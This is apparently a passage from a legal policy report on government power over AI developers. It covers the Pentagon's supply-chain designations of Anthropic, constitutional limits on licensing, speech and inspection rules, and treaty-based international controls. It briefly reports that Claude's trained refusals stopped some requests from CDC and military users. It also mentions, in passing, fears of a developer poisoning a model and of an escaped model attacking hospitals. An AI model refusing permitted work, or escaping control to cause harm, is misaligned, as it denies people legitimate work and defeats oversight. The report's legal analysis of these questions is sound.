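No court is known to have ruled on the June export order, so the best evidence of how judges would respond is the litigation over the Pentagon's March 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth designated the company under two procurement statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

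### The two procurement statutes

The two designations rest on 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, as Anthropic explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 applies only to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced it, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), to a worry in Congress that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too.

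| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more widely |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
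| Where a company sues | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld, 2–1 (September 25) |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under section 3252, the Secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

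Neither law lets the Pentagon ban a company from ordinary commerce. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier for the agency's work. The Justice Department told Lin that section 3252 was narrower still, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On that reading, contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

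Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. One Anthropic partner had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

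### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two were discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

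Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Lin's order, Amodei kept these two because he thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In his February 24, 2026 ultimatum, Hegseth threatened both the designation and use of the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

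The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, produced a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26, and in August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

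To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive. Lin found evidence of the motive in the government's documents, where Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract would have been enough to prompt the same actions. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and Lin read the government's filings as a concession that it would have acted against the company even if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

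She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which she read as targeting covert sabotage rather than a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing.

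The Pentagon had also broken procedural rules. It kept no record of any milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in its regulations. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim, based on the steel seizure case *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and she held that this did not show that he lacked the authority. Presidents have much more control over what their own agencies buy than over who runs a private steel mill, so *Youngstown* was likely to help Anthropic less here than it would against an order to stop training a model.

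### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court had signalled its approach on April 8, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

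Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September 2026 decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He relied on Anthropic's influence over Claude before delivery. The company trains the model to refuse certain tasks and follow a written set of principles, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the statute, because it could not be sure Claude would perform as needed.

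He also gave Hegseth wide latitude and treated weighing a new technology's risks as part of the Secretary's job. At the hearing in May, he and Rao had questioned whether judges could second-guess such a decision at all. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

That reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since they all train models to refuse some requests and none can fully predict how a model will behave. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

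Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct met the statutory definition. The best argument on her side is that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it refers to underhand conduct. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative history points to different threats. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress chose "any person" in 2018, although the older military law requires "an adversary". That wording shows that the person need not be an enemy, but it does not make an openly stated contract term a form of manipulation.

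On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is publicly known as of early December, and the exclusion remains in force.

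### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from what each court had to decide. Lin applied a statute that requires the involvement of an adversary, and she reviewed all the government's actions against Anthropic, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business with the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. A government-wide ban looks more like punishment than a military customer's refusal to use a product does.

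The courts also considered different evidence and applied different tests. Courts normally review an agency's decision using only the agency's own file, and they defer to its expertise. Lin could look beyond that file, and considered Michael's "very close" email, because Anthropic had brought constitutional claims and shown signs of a false justification. Her retaliation test also shifted the burden to the government once Anthropic had shown a retaliatory motive.

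The two courts also interpreted similar events differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in either incident, while Katsas thought that past refusals and the dispute over the operation gave the Pentagon reason to doubt Claude.

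The difference in statutes does not fully explain why Katsas and Lin disagreed over free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon and found that the refusal alone would not have led to the same measures. Michael's references to the press make Lin's account of the motive more convincing, at least for the wider campaign against Anthropic.

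### *Ralls* and the right to see the evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading case on what the government must tell a company before acting against it on security grounds. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

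In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit held that the bar on judicial review did not prevent the company from challenging the procedure. It also held that the government had to notify Ralls, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before taking its property. The court did not decide whether the wind farms threatened national security.

Lin cited *Ralls* because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access if it had seen Michael's memo. The D.C. Circuit had applied the same principle on August 18 to Hesai, a Chinese sensor manufacturer that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Hesai won the right to see the unclassified material and reply, but the court left it on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

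Five weeks later, Katsas found that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon notified it promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterward. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argues that Congress required notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion. Section 4713 allows the Pentagon to delay these steps for an urgent security interest, but the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, which casts doubt on the urgency.

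A developer that received another order like the one in June could cite *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence. Officials could still claim that the danger was too urgent for them to wait. Even if the developer won, it might get only a better chance to make its case, and the same officials could then make the same decision.

### What the rulings mean for power over developers

Exclusion from government purchasing can seriously harm a company, but it does not stop the company from training or selling models. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, yet it released Fable 5 to the public in June while the section 4713 exclusion was in force. The government would need a different law to license or halt a model, and a court would have less reason to treat such an order as a customer's choice.

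The majority's deference could still help the government in such a case. If judges accept a prediction of danger on thin evidence, a developer will struggle to disprove it, particularly under export law, where Congress has limited judicial review. Lin's ruling is more useful to a developer that can show the government had a bad motive, because officials' posts and emails may undermine their formal explanation.

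Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the designation as a security judgment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits, an arrangement commanders would not want to depend on.

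This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin accepted it could do. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would not achieve that. It does not explain why Trump banned Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government also kept negotiating with the company and later worked with it on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

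The episode therefore supports the critics of broad discretion more than its defenders, even though the Pentagon had a legitimate concern about relying on Claude. Officials used an anti-sabotage law in a contract dispute, and two of the three appeals judges let them. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. A defense bill before Congress in July would have barred the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

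## What the Constitution allows

Anthropic's litigation depended largely on the wording of two procurement statutes, which Congress could change. A developer challenging a clear new licensing law would have to rely on the Constitution, mainly on its protections for speech, property, fair procedure and privacy from searches, which bind Congress as well as the President. *Youngstown* and the major questions doctrine restrain the executive only when it lacks clear authority from Congress, so a well-drafted statute would remove both obstacles.

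Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing regime could survive in court if Congress created it and included procedural safeguards. They expect a law that classified AI research to have much more trouble in court. Both conclusions look right, but some of their readings of the cases need correcting. Their paper excludes compensation for property and does not discuss searches.

### "The agency may block unsafe models"

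Suppose Congress enacted that one sentence. A developer could attack it, or the agency's use of it, in three ways.

A legal challenge could start with the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that a decision this important needed clearer authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher are certain that an approval regime for AI would also count as major, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The one-sentence statute clearly authorises the agency to block a release, but it would give much weaker support for stopping a training run or licensing data centres.

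The major questions doctrine is less certain to apply to a security order against one company. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy, and only three justices relied on it in the tariff decision.

The developer could also dispute what the words mean. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's careful and consistent view. A judge would therefore decide whether "model" includes a version that an outsider has retrained, or whether "unsafe" includes a chatbot that spreads political falsehoods. Congress can keep more of these choices with the agency by expressly giving it discretion to define a term within stated limits. *Loper Bright* rests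 on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it helps a company less against an export order, which Congress exempted from that act.

Finally, the developer could argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is a low bar. The Supreme Court has not struck down a grant of power to an agency on this ground since 1935, and in 1943 it accepted "public interest" as a standard for licensing broadcasters. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. It also accepted a private company's role in calculating them, because the agency kept the final decision. That reasoning helps the FRONTIER Act, under which private auditors report a danger but the Commerce Secretary decides what to do.

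The one-sentence statute would probably survive this challenge. But the Court expects more guidance when an agency's power is broader, and three justices want a stricter test. Congress could easily reduce the risk by naming the dangers it has in mind, as the FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds for deaths and damage.

### Whether code and weights are speech

The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the leading cases on software arose from an earlier dispute over export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court withdrew the opinion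 so it could rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

Other courts followed part of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

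Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They compare weights to machine-readable object code. The Ninth Circuit panel gave no opinion on object code, as Judge Krause pointed out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), although Mark and Scher say it refused to protect it. The Second Circuit treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another.

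The New Jersey case better supports their conclusion. The state had banned distributing files for 3D-printing guns to people without a manufacturer's licence. Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, held that purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. Judges must look at who is communicating with whom through the code, and why. The company, Defense Distributed, lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files did or what ideas they conveyed.

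The law may soon change. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the docket shows no decision yet on whether the Court will hear the case (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

Under Krause's test, a company that releases weights as a product would struggle to claim First Amendment protection. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can study its internal workings has a better claim. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine, and that even a skilled engineer cannot read a list of billions of numbers. That argument gets weaker as researchers learn to interpret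 weights.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. A ban that kept people from using a model at all might also violate their rights, as a ban on selling a video game would, but most people use models hosted by the developer and do not need the weights.

### Answers and training choices

In a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies, the first judge to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech was "not prepared" to say they were. The case settled without a final ruling, according to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), which argues that many answers deserve protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) accuses the judge of deciding "in the teeth of law and logic".

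Mark and Scher take a middle position that seems likely to prevail. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but a person who uses one to write an essay does, and so do the essay's readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail, even though much of it came from foreign governments. American subscribers who lost Fable 5 in June could have made a similar argument without having to show that Anthropic was speaking through the model.

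Anthropic could also claim that training is editing, since the company chooses what Claude will refuse to discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. However, the Court did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decisions to an AI model.

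*Moody* would help a developer most if officials demanded political balance, because the Court said a state may not interfere with private speech to correct what it sees as bias. It would help less against a rule barring models from explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious.

### Research secrecy and permission to publish

Even if AI research or a model counts as speech, the government can sometimes restrict it. The hardest restriction to justify is a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher present the test as whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government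 had not met its heavy burden. Stewart's words are still a fair guide, and the judge who blocked the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979 relied on a similar test.

A law that made AI research secret from the moment it was created would usually fail that test. A paper on cheaper training may help a dangerous project years later, but the harm depends on what many other people do with the paper. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 are a stronger case for secrecy. If one of those weaknesses exposed bank transfers to immediate attack, a court might block publication until the banks had fixed it.

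Congress has more freedom to restrict what people disclose if they have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. A secrecy rule for researchers who accept security clearances would therefore be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one that covered every professor.

Courts are more tolerant of licensing, in which an official must approve something before its release. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last three come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing rule still needs clear standards if it is content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what the speech is about, although Mark and Scher say such a rule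 needs none of the four safeguards. When the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit rules for events in parks in 2002, it did not apply *Freedman*'s requirements but still insisted on standards clear enough for a court to review.

The export regulations in Bernstein's case lacked these safeguards. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that they let officials "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). Lutnick's unexplained and open-ended June letter to Anthropic had similar defects. The limits on judicial review of export decisions help Commerce when a company disputes the statute's meaning, but they would hurt it if a court decided that the order restricted speech.

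The FRONTIER Act is stronger on standards and the burden of proof, and it allows constitutional claims immediately. Its weakness is that a judge must wait about 45 days to review the evidence on other grounds. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because it allows open-ended requests for material and provides no special way to appeal them.

Even with safeguards, the government needs a good reason for a rule. If the rule is content-neutral, the government must show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. If the rule is based on content, the government must show a compelling interest and narrow tailoring, a test it rarely meets.

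Mark and Scher think AI safety tests could concern either conduct or speech. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures conduct, while a test of whether it will write a recipe for nerve gas requires an official to judge words. Critics could also point to research suggesting that safety training can worsen a model's political bias.

The government's best precedent under the stricter test is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The government is also helped by *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the justices unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave considerable weight to the government's security judgment.

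But both laws targeted foreign adversaries or terrorist groups. A rule that stopped an American company from publishing a model for everyone would need more evidence. The court in *Junger v. Daley* warned that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule will materially reduce them. Developers would argue that it won't, because Americans can already download Chinese models.

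### What the government must pay for

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The government may take the property if it has legal authority and pays, so this rule affects how much a measure costs more than whether it is legal.

The government would most clearly owe compensation if it seized a developer. In 1943 it took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay one owner's operating losses. In a 1949 case about a laundry the Army had taken over during the war, the Court held that the government also owed the owner for the customers it lost. By that reasoning, the government would have to pay a developer for more than its buildings and chips, and the total for a leading developer would be very large.

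An order to stop work costs the government much less. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for the war effort. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. Courts now weigh how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Anthropic would have had a weak claim to compensation for the 18 days without Fable 5.

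A permanent ban on a finished model would be a closer case, especially if Congress had imposed no licensing rule when the developer paid for the training. But the Court said in 1992 that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. That comment came in a case about land, so it is not a firm rule for software.

If the government forces developers to admit inspectors, it may be taking property and have to pay for it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day. It made an exception for reasonable safety inspections that are a condition of a licence. A similar condition could let inspectors enter a developer's premises without the government compensating the developer.

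Trade secrets also count as property. Monsanto had given federal regulators confidential data on its pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it secret, but not if Monsanto had known when it submitted the data that the law allowed the disclosure. A testing law should therefore state from the start who may see the weights and what officials may do with them. If an agency promised to use the weights only for testing and then gave them to the Pentagon, the developer would have a strong takings claim.

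The government must also follow a fair procedure before it takes away a licence. Mark and Scher point to a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law under which the state suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later, as they have long done with diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, so that a developer never acquires a permanent right to one.

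### When inspectors may enter without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they show that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a surprise police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. The Court held that such inspections require a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that gives owners fair notice and limits when, where and what officers can search.

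The Court later refused to extend this exception to hotels. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to challenge the demand before facing a penalty. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

AI development isn't on that list, so today a developer could refuse entry to an inspector who has no warrant. Congress might be able to change that. In a 1981 case on mine inspections, the Court said it would be absurd if new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections because their regulation was recent. Still, *Patel* suggests that judges would look for a real risk and a detailed system of regulation, not just a label in a statute.

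Congress could avoid testing this point by requiring inspectors to get a warrant from a judge, or by letting developers challenge a demand before they have to comply. Either step might take days, which is tolerable for a routine audit. If a model had escaped and was attacking hospitals, officials could rely on the existing emergency exception and enter at once.

### Four measures, from safest to most exposed

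| Measure | If the President acts without a new statute | Under a clear statute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Possible for some information under the Defense Production Act | Very likely valid |
| Testing before release | No clear authority over a purely domestic release | Probably valid |
| Government takeover | Unlawful | Probably valid if the government pays |
| Ban on publishing weights | No clear authority over publication inside the country | Uncertain |

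**Mandatory reporting** is the constitutionally safest measure, especially if the government keeps the reports confidential. A duty to publish is harder to defend because it compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts have been lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but have become less willing to put laws in that category.

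The first big case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it, but he applied a stricter test instead of the lenient one and said xAI might still win later. His ruling distinguished disclosure to the public from reports to the government, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

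Keeping reports confidential does not remove every constitutional problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law because it required online businesses to give opinions on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. A federal law should therefore require facts, such as the size of a training run, the results of specified tests and the details of any security breach. It should be more careful about requiring opinions, such as whether a model spreads "misinformation".

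xAI also argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own data was especially sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Confidential reports would weaken that argument further.

**Testing before release** is riskier, since it delays a product and requires access to secrets. A short deadline would help most. Congress could, for example, let a developer launch after 30 days unless the agency had issued a written finding of danger, and let a judge review that finding within days. The law should also name the capabilities officials may test for, so they cannot block a model's release because of its political answers. If Congress exempted the agency from seeking public comment to save time, it would have to put more of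 the standards in the statute, or a court might find that officials had too much discretion.

**A government takeover** is the measure most open to legal challenge if the President acts alone, because *Youngstown* would control the case. A clear statute would strengthen the government's legal position more here than for any other measure, since Congress can authorise a seizure and pay for it. Congress should write the law for a class of companies instead of naming one, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular person or company without a trial. Buying a developer would not give officials unlimited power to ban competing models or control what users may ask.

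**A ban on publishing weights** is the most open of the four measures to constitutional challenge, assuming a statute clearly authorizes each one. If a court finds that the ban takes property, the government can compensate the owner, but compensation cannot cure a violation of free speech. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, and the answer matters more for this ban than for the other three measures.

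The ban would have the best chance of surviving in court if Congress limited it to models that had shown a specified dangerous ability in testing, and left developers free to publish papers, source code and descriptions of their methods. It should also let approved researchers study the weights and let the public use a safeguarded version online. Officials would need to prove that the model gave attackers more help than models already available for download, and would have to present new evidence to renew the ban as other models caught up. A ban on all open-weight models above a computing threshold would be simpler to enforce, but it would cover many harmless models and be much harder to defend.

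## How an international body's decisions could bind

An international organisation has no power over a developer until governments grant it some by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join. Each government has to decide how much of the organisation's authority to accept before it knows which decisions will go against it.

### Treaty duties, later decisions and orders to companies

Most treaties state their members' duties in the text. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*. A government that ratifies such a text knows what it is accepting. The duty falls on the state, which must then pass laws to control its own companies. But members find it hard to change the text. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation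 Treaty have never amended it since it took effect in 1970.

Some treaties also let members make later decisions that bind every member, including those that voted no. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can "adjust" the timetable for cutting chemicals already on its list. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new timetable binds every member about six months later, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

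A treaty on AI could commit members to limiting the computing power used in training and leave the exact limit to later votes, since any fixed number would soon be out of date.

The UN Security Council can bind far more states. Every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions, and in Resolution 1540 of 2004 it ordered all of them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could in theory order every country to license large training runs. But a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the Council could not bind the United States or China against its will.

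Very few international bodies can give orders to a company. Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, is the best example. The European Commission's inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites in any member country, and if a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also punish the company directly by cutting off financial help, putting it under outside management for up to four months, or withdrawing its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission placed a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States, and the court upheld the decision.

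Euratom can do this because its members share a court and had already agreed to common institutions, while the United States and China have neither. Even Euratom's inspectors have no authority over material set aside for defence.

### How the nuclear and chemical inspectorates work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects only where a state has agreed to inspection. Most states have, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. Each state declares its material, and inspectors check its records against what is there.

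The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for safeguarded material. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to fix it and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. A simple majority of those voting is enough, so no country has a veto at this stage.

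The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials it supplied. The General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Economic sanctions must come from the Security Council or individual governments.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also starts from declarations. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists its other methods as routine inspections of declared sites, challenge inspections, investigations of alleged use, and analysis of samples by a network of approved laboratories.

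The challenge inspection is the most useful of these as a model for AI. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The 41-country Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 countries, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is complying.

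No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government might worry about exposing its intelligence sources, prompting a request in return, or finding nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how the procedure would work against a state determined to resist.

After an inspection, the Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance. The conference of all member states can then suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures against it, or take a grave case to the United Nations.

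### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control broke down partly over the veto. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity with military potential, license the rest, and inspect freely. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch also added a condition, missing from the State Department's earlier version, that violators would face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

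The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before discussing controls, and to keep the veto. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in those years, so in Moscow's view, giving up the veto would let America's friends vote to punish the Soviet Union. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

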